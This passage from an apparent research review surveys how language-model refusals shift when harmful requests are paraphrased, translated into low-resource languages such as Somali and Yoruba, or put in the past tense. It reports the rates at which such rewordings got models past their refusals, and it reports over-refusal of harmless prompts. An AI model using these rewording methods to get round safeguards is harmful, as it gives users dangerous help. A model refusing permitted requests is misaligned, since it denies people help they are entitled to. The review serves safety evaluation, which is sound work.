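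The researchers prepared every variant in advance and sent the same text to all five models. Some earlier studies had asked the model under test to do the rewording, which makes it hard to tell a safe model from one that is bad at rewording. Chat models used to prepare the text tend to refuse or soften harmful requests, but translation software does not.

The models ran at temperature 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it gave usable harmful help. None of the tested models came from Anthropic, the judge's developer. One person labeled 185 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. Zhou and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.86 for unsafe help and 0.91 for refusals. For unsafe help, it was 0.92 on English answers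 and at least 0.81 on the others, so the judge does not seem to have misread the Chinese answers badly.

Claude also rated whether each variant kept the intent of its seed. It judged that 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of translations and 94.1% of the mixed versions did, but only 82.4% of the indirect framings, some of which had turned a request into an abstract question. Because Claude did both jobs, the same misjudgment could affect both. Still, leaving out the variants that failed this check hardly changed the union.

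| Model | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, worst single form | Union of five forms | Newly unsafe | Newly refused (harmless prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

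No variant was the most dangerous for every model. Of the 20 comparisons between a variant and the original, six were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and only one of those six was an increase in unsafe help. But for every model, the share of requests that got unsafe help in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the rate for the model's worst single form, because different requests failed in different forms.

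To measure the noise floor, Zhou and colleagues sent the original prompts five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's wording changed in 98% of the repeats, but none of the 370 seeds became newly unsafe in either model. With 370 seeds, the true floor could still be as high as about 1%. The new exposure in these two models, 9.2% and 6.2%, is well above that, so rewording must account for nearly all of it.

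Zhou and colleagues did not measure a floor for the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest new exposure at 13.0%. Larsen found that floors differed a lot between models even at temperature 0, which is a reason for some caution. But the two studies are not directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues used a yes-or-no label for unsafe help and none of their four categories covers copyright, where Larsen found the most instability. Most of Gemini's 13.0% is probably due to wording, but the evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o-mini.

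Rewording also made the models refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues put 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that merely sound risky, through the same process. The models answered between 6.0% and 18.0% of them in the original wording but refused them in another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this was well above the rate of newly unsafe seeds. Rewording therefore seems to change decisions in both directions, and a developer who tested only harmful prompts would miss the new refusals. The comparison between the two columns is rough, because the harmless prompts cover different topics and the noise floor comes from the harmful ones.

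Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harm. On the Chinese translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often than on the originals (58.6% against 71.4%) but also gave less unsafe help (7.8% against 14.9%). *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports a similar pattern when words that trigger refusals are replaced. In five Qwen3.5 models of different sizes, these substitutions lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 7.6 to 19.5 points, while the share of answers that a separate grader rated harmful rose by at most 2.6 points. For these models, a test that counts refusals would record many more flips than one that counts usable help.

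Zhou and colleagues' results are also limited in scope. The five models they tested were already not the newest when the study appeared in August 2026. Three of the four variants came from the same translation software, so they may share its quirks. The fourth, the indirect framing, did not come from that software, and on its own it produced new exposure of 4.1% in GPT-4o-mini, 4.6% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% in DeepSeek-V3. It is also one of the two variants that stay entirely in English, so it is a better guide than the full union to the effect of rewording within a language.

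On average, testing one of the five forms found 53% of the seeds in the union, and testing three found 85%. Three wordings may not be enough in general, because the five forms are not a sample of the ways people might phrase a request, and a sixth could add failures that none of the five produced.

### Two calculations from the results

The only significant increase in unsafe help was for GPT-4o-mini on the Chinese translations. It gave unsafe help with 28 of the 370 original prompts and 50 of the translations, a rise of 5.9 percentage points. Its response went from safe to unsafe for 24 prompts and from unsafe to safe for 2.

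The exact McNemar test asks whether a split like this could easily be chance. It ignores the 344 seeds whose result stayed the same, since they favor neither wording. If the two wordings were equally risky, each of the 26 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 2 would then be

2 × (1 + 26 + 325) / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.00001.

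The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to get zero, one or two heads in 26 tosses, and the doubling covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. Running 20 tests makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance, but even multiplying the probability by 20 leaves it at about 0.0002.

The same test is much less useful for detecting small effects. Across the 20 comparisons, the median number of changed seeds was 26. With so few, the test has a good chance of detecting an effect only if at least about 78% of the changes go the same way. The 14 nonsignificant comparisons are therefore weak evidence that those variants had no effect.

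The other calculation concerns how much the failures overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rates on the five forms were 14.9%, 14.3%, 7.8%, 6.5% and 7.3%. If failing in one form had nothing to do with failing in another, the union would be

1 − (0.851 × 0.857 × 0.922 × 0.935 × 0.927) ≈ 41.7%.

If instead all the failures came from the same group of seeds, the union would equal the highest single rate, 14.9%. The actual figure was 27.8%, roughly halfway between the two. So a request that failed in one form was more likely than average to fail in another, which suggests that some requests are more prone to failure however they are worded. But nearly half of the seeds in the union were safe in the original wording, so the form mattered too.

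Zhou and colleagues also use this comparison to argue that the union is not just a result of measuring five times. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than the noise floor, because pure noise would also produce a union below 41.7% if some requests were close to the point at which a model switches from refusing to helping and most were far from it. Random changes would then mainly affect the requests near that point, repeatedly.

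### More tries for each request

Studies with more variants show the same clustering. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started from about 65 prompts that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had each refused and altered every prompt 25 times. GPT-4.1 gave at least partial help with 5.3% of the altered prompts and GPT-4o with 4.4%. For 31.8% of the original prompts given to GPT-4.1 and 27.7% of those given to GPT-4o, at least one altered version got such help. If the failures had been independent, these shares would have been about 74% and 67%.

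The type of content requested explained much of the clustering. GPT-4.1 gave some help with 24.0% of the altered prompts that asked for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, and GPT-4o with 16.0%. Neither model helped with working malware. Heverin calls the study exploratory, and its figures are hard to interpret as flip rates. Some alterations asked for less detail or a more abstract description, which can change the right response. The model had also already refused every seed prompt, so random variation could show up only as a new failure.

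*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used far more repetition, with 100 answers for each wording of 100 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their most harmful rewording. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Choosing the worst rewording after seeing the results makes rewording look riskier than it is, even though each wording got the same number of tries. If Llama had an independent 11% chance of failing on each of eight rewordings, it would fail on at least one of them for about 61% of requests, even though none was riskier than the original. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so chance probably explains less than this. A fairer test would split the answers to the original wording into as many batches of 100 as there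 are rewordings, then compare the worst batch with the worst rewording.

### Requests with good and bad uses

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose and are harder for a refusal policy to handle than plainly harmful ones. Its 805 prompts are divided into 115 sets, each about a single task. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the request, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four people then reviewed the sets. The reviewers judged the intent of the dual-use prompts to be valid 97.8% of the time.

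The three main versions are not policy-equivalent, since the benign one deserves full help and the malicious one does not. But an answer to any of them should be safe. Uppaal and colleagues write *S* = 1 for a safe answer and *S* = 0 for an unsafe one, and define triplet safety over *N* sets as

(1/*N*) Σ *S*(benign) × *S*(dual-use) × *S*(malicious).

The product is 1 only if all three answers are safe, so triplet safety is the share of sets with three safe answers. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of sets in which at least one version gets an unsafe answer.

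Triplet safety, the share of three-prompt sets in which every answer is safe, can differ a lot from average safety, the share of all answers that are safe. If a model gives 60 unsafe answers to 300 prompts in 100 sets, its average safety is 80%. Its triplet safety is also 80% if all the unsafe answers fall in the same 20 sets, but 40% if they fall in 60 different sets. Among the 20 models that Uppaal and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

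To avoid rewarding blanket refusal, Uppaal and colleagues also multiply each answer's safety by its helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, much as OpenAI does in safe-completion training. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. Even a very good model would score below 1, because it can give only limited help with the malicious prompts.

The benchmark tests rewording by presenting each dual-use request in five wordings, the original and four paraphrases. Averaged over the models, 53.24% of these groups of five got only safe answers, 21.39% got only unsafe answers and 25.37% got a mixture. An invariance test would flag only the mixed groups, even though the models did worse on the groups with only unsafe answers.

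These shares also limit how many answers were unsafe in total. A mixed group of five has between one and four unsafe answers, so the overall unsafe rate must lie between

21.39% + (1/5 × 25.37%) ≈ 26.5%

and

21.39% + (4/5 × 25.37%) ≈ 41.7%.

This is more precise than the *f*/2 bound and its version for larger groups, because the grader marks which answers were wrong as well as whether they differed.

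Some of the 25.37% may reflect random sampling rather than sensitivity to wording. Five of the models ran at temperature 0, but the 15 that Uppaal and colleagues reached through hosted services ran at their default temperatures. If a model had a 10% chance of answering a request unsafely each time, five identical prompts would produce a mixed group 41% of the time. The 25.37% is much higher than the new exposure that Zhou and colleagues found. Requests near the boundary may well be more sensitive to wording, but random sampling could also explain part of the difference. Running the original dual-use prompts repeatedly would show how much.

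The automatic grader may also have underestimated harm. Four people rated a sample of answers from Llama 3.3 70B for harm on a scale from 0 to 3. On dual-use prompts, the grader's scores were an average of 0.71 lower than theirs. If it was equally lenient with the other models, more of the answers were unsafe than reported. With a stricter grader, the number of mixed groups could rise or fall, since some safe groups would become mixed and some mixed groups would become entirely unsafe.

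### Whether the model can tell that a prompt needs limits

A model could give an unsafe answer to a dual-use request for at least two reasons. It may treat the request as needing no special care, or it may be able to classify the request as needing care but still include unsafe details in its answer.

Uppaal and colleagues tried to separate detection failures from execution failures with a follow-up question. They took the dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely, showed it each prompt again without its earlier answer, and asked whether an unrestricted answer, a constrained answer or a refusal would be appropriate. If the model chose the unrestricted answer, they counted a detection failure. If it chose a constrained answer or a refusal, they counted an execution failure, because the model had picked out the right kind of response but had not given it.

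Both kinds of failure were common, but the mix varied considerably between models, even between some with similar rates of unsafe answers. GPT-5.4 was among the models that more often chose a constrained answer or a refusal after answering unsafely, which Uppaal and colleagues consider consistent with its safe-completion training. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, because a model that already classifies a prompt correctly may not need more examples of risky prompts.

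An execution failure resembles the case of BERT, which seemed to have the grammar it needed but didn't use it for inference. The failure shows that the model can classify the prompt correctly when asked, but not that it made the same classification while writing its original answer. The follow-up question mentions constraints and refusal, which might make the model more cautious. At a temperature above 0, the model might also give a different answer if asked again.

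The test would be stronger if it also asked the same question about the benign versions of the prompts, which would show whether the model was distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones. It uses only prompts that the model had answered unsafely, so a model that chose "constrained answer" for every prompt, including harmless ones, would appear to detect every harmful prompt and fail only in execution.

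A constrained answer may still be unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues found that 58.14% of the answers that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were unsafe, compared with 52.06% of direct answers. When a model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that instead, 18.65% of its answers were unsafe. These results suggest that leaving out step-by-step instructions is an unreliable way to make an answer safe. They do not prove that vagueness makes an answer worse, because the models may have kept to generalities on the riskier prompts.

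### Paraphrases of harmless requests

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied over-refusal on a larger scale. They asked whether a model that refuses one harmless prompt accepts others that are nearly the same. Their data set, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts, built by paraphrasing each of 2,000 seed prompts from existing over-refusal benchmarks five times.

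The confusion rate is based on comparing each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. A score for each pair measures how differently the model processes the two prompts, using its internal representations of the words, the probabilities it assigns to them and how predictable each whole prompt is to the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score is at least 0.75.

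Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen3 8B refused 500, each about 4.7% of the total, but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen refuses about as often as Mistral but much more consistently.

That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The five accepted prompts can come from anywhere in the data set, so they need not be paraphrases of the refused one. A model could refuse every version of a request, and the method would still find five accepted prompts about something else. The score also rises as the model's processing of two prompts diverges, which can happen just because the prompts are less alike. Each model's score depends on its own internal representations and probabilities, so a gap between two models' scores may partly reflect a difference of scale. A simpler measure would be the share of seeds with at least one accepted and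 one refused version.

Even that would depend on how closely the paraphrases match. Anonto and colleagues checked that each paraphrase kept the intent of its seed by using a program that represents sentences as lists of numbers, and accepted any pair with a similarity of at least 0.60, where 1 is the maximum. That threshold is loose, because requests for different things can score well above it if they are about the same subject. A request to get into a neighbor's email account would probably pass as a paraphrase of a request to get back into one's own. Another filter kept only prompts with a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70, so some of the "harmless" prompts may deserve a cautious answer.

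The labels are a further weakness. Anonto and colleagues marked an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot", and otherwise as an acceptance. A helpful answer that begins with an apology would count as a refusal, and a polite change of subject would count as an acceptance. When Xie and colleagues compared graders with human labels on unsafe requests, keyword matching reached a kappa of only 0.37, compared with 0.81 for a small language model trained for the task. These errors matter most for models that rarely refuse. If keyword matching mislabeled 2% of the prompts that Mistral 7B actually answered, it would add about 200 false refusals to a total of 499.

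## Translation and low-resource languages

Translating a request changes every word but usually shouldn't change the right response. Translation is a harder test than paraphrasing because developers do most of their safety training in English. The hardest cases are low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported that GPT-4 gave usable help with 79% of harmful requests in at least one of several low-resource languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that both ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

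Those models are long out of date. Studies from 2026 still find that many models refuse much less often in low-resource languages, but the gap is small in at least one recent commercial model. In small models, much of the gap comes from answers that neither refuse nor help.

### How far refusal falls

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages and on a matching set in English. The model refused about 90% of the English requests, compared with 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. The order roughly follows how much text exists in each language. But each request accounts for about 7 percentage points, so the gap between Yoruba and Igala is only about three requests.

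Faruna also defines a measure of how much English refusal behavior is lost in another language. If *R*(EN) is the refusal rate in English and *R*(L) the rate in language L, the loss is

1 − *R*(L)/*R*(EN).

For Igala, this gives 1 − 0.35/0.90 ≈ 0.61. The published figure, 0.55, is the difference between the two rates, and the figures for the other three languages have the same problem. This doesn't affect the refusal rates, but anyone comparing the losses with those in another study would need to recalculate them.

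Two features of the design could make the fall look larger than it is. Faruna's program recognized refusals mainly by English phrases such as "cannot" and "apologize", so it could have counted a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The English requests were also blunt, while the others used a cultural frame such as folklore or historical research, so the language and the framing changed together. Faruna considers language the main factor and writes that Gemini also refused framed requests in English at high rates, but gives no figures. At least part of the gap is real, though, since Faruna describes a case in each of the four languages where Gemini gave harmful content that it had not given in English.

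Dahir (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *SomaliBench Eval*, using 100 harmful requests from two public English benchmarks and a Somali translation of each request. Dahir sent them to four open models small enough to run on a personal computer, at temperature 0. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labeled each answer as a refusal, help or unclear, which meant incoherent, off topic or in an unrelated language.

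| Model | English: refused | English: helped | Somali: refused | Somali: helped | Somali: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

All four models refused far less often in Somali than in English, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Llama refused 93 requests only when they were in English and none only when they were in Somali.

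### Answers that neither refuse nor help

The models refused fewer harmful requests in Somali, but most of the answers that replaced refusals were unclear. Llama's refusal rate fell by 93 percentage points, while its rate of unsafe compliance rose by only 12 points. Aya refused 78 fewer requests in Somali, and the number it helped with also fell, from 17 to 4. Together, the four models helped with 30 of 400 harmful requests in Somali, up from 21.

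Unclear answers make flips harder to count, because the error bound for matched pairs assumes that a model either refuses or helps. Llama flipped on 12% of the pairs if only a change from refusal to help counts, and on 93% if a change from refusal to an unclear answer counts too. The 12% figure is the better guide to harm, but the 93% figure shows how rarely a Somali speaker would get a recognizable refusal.

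To test whether the models could use Somali, Dahir gave them 50 harmless Somali prompts and graded the answers by hand. Gemma's answers were helpful 32% of the time and the other three models' at most 2%, so those three could hardly answer any question in Somali, harmful or not. Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones, so its refusals in Somali seem to have had little to do with harm. The two refusal rates come from different prompts and different graders, but the difference is large.

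Excluding the unclear answers gives a rough idea of how often each model refused when its answer was readable. Gemma refused 60 of 70 requests (86%), Qwen 25 of 29 (86%), and Llama only 7 of 19 (37%). Llama's lower rate suggests that it lost some of its safety behavior as well as its fluency, though 19 answers is a small sample.

Models can also refuse harmful requests less often in languages they handle reasonably well. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that the fewer resources a language has, the less often models refuse harmful requests in it, though they still answer harmless ones.

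Reporting only one kind of failure can make languages look more different than they are. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of culturally grounded prompts in African languages, separates answers that comply with a harmful request from those that deflect it without refusing. Igbo had a much higher deflection rate than Chichewa, although both are in the lowest-resource group. When the researchers combined the two kinds of failure, lower-resource languages did worse, as expected.

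### Whether the answers are useful

Souly, Lu and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that many evaluations overstated how well attacks on safeguards worked, because they gave too much credit to answers that did not refuse but were useless. They also found that methods for getting past a model's refusals, including translation into low-resource languages, tended to make its answers worse. A model that gives a garbled answer to a dangerous question has failed to refuse, but the answer may add little risk.

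Dahir's results mostly support this for small models. Dahir reread the 30 Somali answers that the judge had labeled as help and found only nine coherent passages written mainly in Somali, all from Gemma. The other 21 included short assertions, repetitive or ungrammatical Somali, and mixed-language technical text with a lot of code. Some of the technical text could still have been useful, since code does not depend on good Somali. Dahir did not score how useful or dangerous the answers were.

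The objection is weaker for languages that a model knows well. Zhou and colleagues counted only usable harmful help and found a clear increase when they prompted GPT-4o-mini with Chinese translations.

Incoherence is also an unreliable protection, because it disappears as models improve. Gemma, the best of Dahir's four models at Somali, gave all nine of the coherent harmful answers. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a similar problem in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt, and the low rates of measured harm often reflected poor comprehension. The study therefore recommends reporting how well a model understood the prompts alongside any measure of harm.

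However, a model can be both fluent and safe. In the same study, Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and rarely gave harmful help in any of them. Faruna found that the later Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only about 55% of Yoruba requests. These results seem to conflict, but the two studies used different prompts and measured different things, and Faruna's program would have missed some refusals written in Yoruba.

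### Small models and frontier models

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) provides the most useful comparison of small and large models. Its data set covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and Zulu, with about 1,000 test prompts per language, roughly half safe and half unsafe, along with English versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2,500 answers from each model separately for how they handled safety and for language quality.

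| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 70.0 | 50.6 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 65.8 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

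The safety score covers harmless prompts, which a model should answer, as well as harmful ones, so it differs from a refusal rate. The judge had instructions not to treat an answer as safe just because it was incoherent. In the African languages, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 2.1 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 43.8.

Models that wrote badly in the African languages also tended to score poorly on safety. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, which had extra training in African languages, scored 14.6 points higher on safety in those languages than Qwen3.5 4B, although it scored 8 points lower in English. Language ability therefore probably explains part of the gap, but the two models may differ in other ways.

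Luna's lead calls for some caution because the judge belongs to the same model family. Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of the judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. But they were assessing labels the judge had already chosen, which can make agreement more likely. Azime and colleagues also do not report agreement separately for each model.

In high-resource languages, even a fairly small commercial model can have a very stable refusal rate. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated different parts of harmful prompts into Spanish or Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the prompts in each of the nine arrangements, while a Mistral model's refusal rate varied more.

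Translation can cause over-refusal as well. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals of medical questions, with 400 answers per model in each of nine languages. Of GPT-4o's roughly 16 refusals, 14 were in Zulu (2.0% of questions) or Swahili (1.5%). GPT-5.4 refused about two questions across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *TukaBench* found much more over-refusal, often near 50% of harmless prompts, but no clear difference between English and the African languages. The researchers suspect the models reacted to words that merely sounded unsafe.

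### Results from developers and governments

Developers have published little about safety in individual languages, and even less about low-resource ones. The most detailed figures are in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The share of harmful requests that got a harmless response ranged from 97.53% in Chinese to 98.06% in Hindi, and was 97.64% in English. Over-refusal never exceeded 0.08%.

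An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was more cautious in Hindi than in English. It responded harmlessly to 99.59% of harmful requests in Hindi and 98.37% in English, but it also refused more harmless requests in Hindi (1.11% against 0.39%). Researchers usually report a difference in the opposite direction. The seven languages do not include Somali, Yoruba or any of the other languages in which Dahir, Faruna, and Azime and colleagues found large gaps.

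Other system cards give less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 combines the same seven languages into one rate of harmless responses, which was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% on Anthropic's own website. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety only as a change from the previous model. The section on safe completions in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate results for users under 18 but not for individual languages.

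Government bodies have tested more languages, though on older models. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and other official bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Canada, the United Kingdom and elsewhere tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. They used up to 699 prompts in each language, and native speakers helped check the translations. A judge model and human annotators both assessed whether each answer was safe and relevant, and the human label took precedence when they disagreed.

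On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's, though the researchers did not disclose which model was which. Other languages mostly did slightly worse than English, but stayed within about 10–15% of it. Results were weakest on prompts designed to get around safeguards, where the acceptable share fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. On requests involving private information, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

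These results come from a single run in each language, after repeated runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. It is therefore unclear how much the results for individual prompts would vary between runs.

The English and Cantonese totals were similar because the models were about as likely to give an unacceptable answer only in English as only in Cantonese. The annotators attributed most of these differences to the content of the answers rather than to their own inconsistency. Anthropic's nearly equal rates across seven languages could also hide differences on individual requests, but few are possible when the rates are so close to 100%. If a model fails on 2% of requests in each of two languages, its decisions can differ on at most 4% of requests.

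### Judges that struggle with the language

The judge model in the government tests disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Japanese is not a low-resource language, so ample training text evidently does not guarantee a reliable judge. In some languages, the disagreement rate was as large as the gap between languages that the tests were meant to measure.

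The judge's most common mistake was to accept as safe an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. Such mistakes make a model look safer than it is. If they are more common in one language than another, they can also create an apparent safety gap between the languages or hide a real one.

Refusals also vary in form between languages. Vij and colleagues found that the models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt rejection can seem impolite. In Cantonese, a model would sometimes advise the user against an action or talk at length about legal alternatives without saying that it would not help. A program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss many of these refusals, even with those phrases translated.

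Azime and colleagues ran two refusal detectors on the same answers. An existing multilingual detector measured low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the African languages. A new detector, trained on African-language examples, measured higher rates. The older detector could process only short texts, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a study that relied on the older detector would have overestimated the fall in refusal.

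A judge may also refuse to give a judgment. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 failed to return one for 63% of the unsafe prompts in English and 71% of those in African languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on 5% and 36%. If researchers drop the missing cases, they lose the most harmful prompts, and with Gemini they lose far more of them in the African languages than in English. Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it failed on only 0.11% in either case. Dahir had the same problem with 34 of the 800 answers in the Somali study and labeled those by hand.

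Dahir checked the judge's labels on 74 answers and agreed with all of them. Most of these answers were formulaic refusals or obvious nonsense, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be on harder cases. Dahir also translated the prompts and did the checking alone, so a misunderstanding in the translation could have carried over into the labels.

### Translated prompts and native prompts

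A poor translation can give a prompt a different meaning from the original. When the Canadian team prepared the Cantonese prompts for the government tests, the translation software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct the text heavily. If a translated prompt is unintelligible, an incoherent answer shows little about the model's safety or its grasp of the language.

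Even a perfect translation may be an unfair comparison if the English version is well known. Dahir points out that models may have seen the public English prompts, or something close to them, during training, while they almost certainly never saw the Somali versions. Part of the gap in refusal rates would be due to familiar wording. Testers could check this by rewording the English prompts first. If models also refused the reworded English prompts less often, the gap between those prompts and the Somali ones would be a better estimate of the effect of language.

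Prompts written by native speakers are more realistic, because they contain the names, institutions and disputes that people in a country would mention. But they have no English original to compare them with. Faruna's West African prompts were of this kind, and the blunt English requests paired with them were not close translations.

The African-language prompts in *AFRIGUARD* fall between the two kinds. The model Grok 3 wrote scenarios about particular countries, and then prompts based on them, in English. Google's translation service translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected them. Annotators judged at least 98.9% of the scenarios plausible for nine of the ten language groups, but only 84.8% for Wolof. This method gives closely matched pairs with local content, but because a model first wrote the prompts in English, they may not sound like something a Wolof speaker would have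 typed.

A better design would start with a request that a native speaker wrote in their own language, then have a bilingual person translate it into English. This would change the language while keeping the content and cultural frame the same. Also testing prompts translated from English would show whether the models were reacting to the language itself or to awkward translation.

### When a different answer is right

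Some differences between languages are justified. One of the government prompts treated the use of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as a possible copyright violation. In Canada, where the Cantonese annotators judged the answers, copyright in Eliot's work expired on January 1, 2016, fifty years after the end of the year he died. In a country where protection lasts seventy years after death, the copyright would last until the end of 2035. A model could therefore be right to reproduce the poem for a user in Canada and to refuse a user in the other country.

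The Canadian team wrote its prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts invalid as tests. The relevant difference here is the country rather than the language, since a Cantonese speaker in Toronto is subject to the same copyright law as an English-speaking neighbor.

Testers can avoid much of this ambiguity by naming the place in every version of a prompt. One harmless example from *AFRIGUARD* is a question about the legal requirements for registering a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The right answer depends on Congolese law whether the user asks in Swahili or English, so the two versions are policy-equivalent. If the prompt left out the place, a model that guessed the country from the language could easily be wrong, because people also speak Swahili in Kenya and Tanzania.

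Culture can matter in a similar way. Azime and colleagues built their scenarios partly because existing benchmarks may underrepresent local ethnic tensions and political grievances. A slogan that seems harmless in a literal English translation might be a call to violence where people use it. The translation then leaves out what makes the request harmful, so a model may be right to refuse the original and help with the translation. To make the pair policy-equivalent, the English version would have to explain what the slogan means locally.

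## Changes of tense, style and stated purpose

Putting a request into the past tense changes far fewer words than translating it, and may change little more than a verb. This was often enough to get several leading models of 2024 to answer a request they had refused. It is less clear whether the models were wrong to treat the two versions differently, because changing the tense can change what is being asked.

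### The past-tense study

Developers cannot train a model on every wording of a harmful request, so they rely on it to generalize from limited examples. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) tested whether refusals generalize to the past tense, which they believe is rare in refusal training.

The test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, in ten categories that include fraud, malware, physical harm and harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request 20 times as a question about the past, and the model under test answered each version. Both models ran at temperature 1, so the rewrites and the answers varied. A request counted as a failure if at least one of the 20 answers was unsafe.

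Three judges graded the answers: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and a simple program that looks for refusal phrases. The two judge models compared each answer with the original request, not the rewritten one. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense, 20 tries (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense, 20 tries (Llama 3 judge) | Future tense, 20 tries (GPT-4 judge) |
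|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

Llama 3 8B did best on past-tense requests, but it was also the only one of the five models with a system prompt written to encourage refusals.

The future tense had less effect than the past tense on every model. Each tense got 20 tries, so the number of attempts cannot explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. Their appendix prints the same rewriting instruction for both tenses, presumably because of a copying error, so it is unclear exactly how they produced the future-tense versions.

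### One try and twenty tries

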